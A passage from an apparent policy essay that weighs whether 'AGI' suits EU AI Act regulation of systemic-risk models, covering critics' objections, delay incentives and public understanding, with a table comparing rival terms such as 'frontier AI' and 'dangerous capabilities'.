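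Critics also worry about distraction. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public debate about AI in September 2026, and that mythological language misdirects public concern. Hacker and colleagues warn that large-scale discrimination and systematic false statements by chatbots may fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, because these harms are not specific to the most advanced models.

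That gap exists because the AI Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the best models, not because of the word AGI, which the Act doesn't use. Calling the regulated class AGI would probably widen the gap, because it would be even harder to argue that a biased but mediocre model belonged in the class. Still, one law can regulate both present and future harms, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

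Delay seems the most serious problem with an AGI test, since developers would have a strong incentive to deny that their models were AGI. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than a year before Brockman and Huang made their claims. Under an AGI test, the AI Office might have had no models to supervise in that time, and might still be arguing over whether Astra qualifies.

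Officials could also apply the term AGI too broadly. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, criticises the US government for renaming all AI "Super Intelligence". She argues that if every system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. Similarly, if officials called every chatbot above a compute threshold AGI, they would have no familiar word left for a system that matched people at most things.

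### What the word is good for

The best reason to keep AGI in the discussion is that it helps regulators anticipate harms that have not yet happened. A regulator who looks only at past harms will find it hard to explain why developers should test for loss of control. Salib and Goldstein's article is useful, whatever one thinks of the term, because they ask what law a world with AGI would need and so identify gaps that a review of current products could easily miss.

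Another argument for AGI is that the public has heard of it. Few voters could guess what "high-impact capabilities" means, and a law that nobody understands is hard to defend in public. But people who recognise the term AGI may not know what it means either. CBS News included it in a guide to key terms, presumably because readers keep seeing it and are unsure of its meaning. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Schuett also worries that images of AI in popular culture encourage people to imagine machines as human. A reader who pictures a robot with its own ambitions may overlook a text model that helps somebody attack a hospital's computers.

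Officials can get most of these benefits by saying something like "we want these powers partly because companies are trying to build AGI". This explains to the public why the rules exist and leaves open whether any particular model is AGI.

### Rival terms

If AGI is the wrong name for the regulated models, a writer who doesn't want to repeat "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" still needs something shorter. Each candidate loses something:

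| Term | Main advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | The public knows it, and it names a long-term concern | Models below human level, and narrow dangerous models |
| Frontier AI | It follows the state of the art, as the EU definition does | Dangerous models that are no longer among the best, and weaker models with many users |
| Advanced AI | It is plain English and needs no comparison with people | Any indication of where the class begins or whether breadth matters |
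| AI with dangerous capabilities | It names the concern directly and covers narrow tools | Abilities that nobody has discovered yet, and harm from weak models in wide use |

"Frontier AI" is probably the best shorthand for the EU's class of models with systemic risk, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* uses it that way. But the term can mislead readers comparing jurisdictions, because California's compute threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

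"Advanced AI" is safer but less informative. The International Monetary Fund's steering committee used an even vaguer phrase, "advanced intelligence technologies", in an October 2026 statement, as Bello reports, while the US government was pressing its partners to adopt "super intelligence". The committee's phrase may have been good diplomacy, but it could refer to chatbots, trading software or spy satellites.

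"Dangerous capabilities" comes closest to what most people want a safety law to address. The term would cover a hacking tool or ESM3 without any argument about generality. But a capability alone is a poor measure of risk. Schuett notes that industrial robots and vending machines can both physically manipulate their surroundings, though the robots are far more dangerous. A law would have to specify the danger more closely, and somebody would have to test for it. Tests of a new general model may miss its most important capability because nobody thought to look for it.

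A legislature could use both ideas, with one class for the most advanced general models and another for any model with a listed dangerous ability. One of the remedies the ESM3 paper proposes is a step in this direction. It would amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was not general-purpose. The class could then include models that only design proteins, so AGI would not be a sensible name for it.
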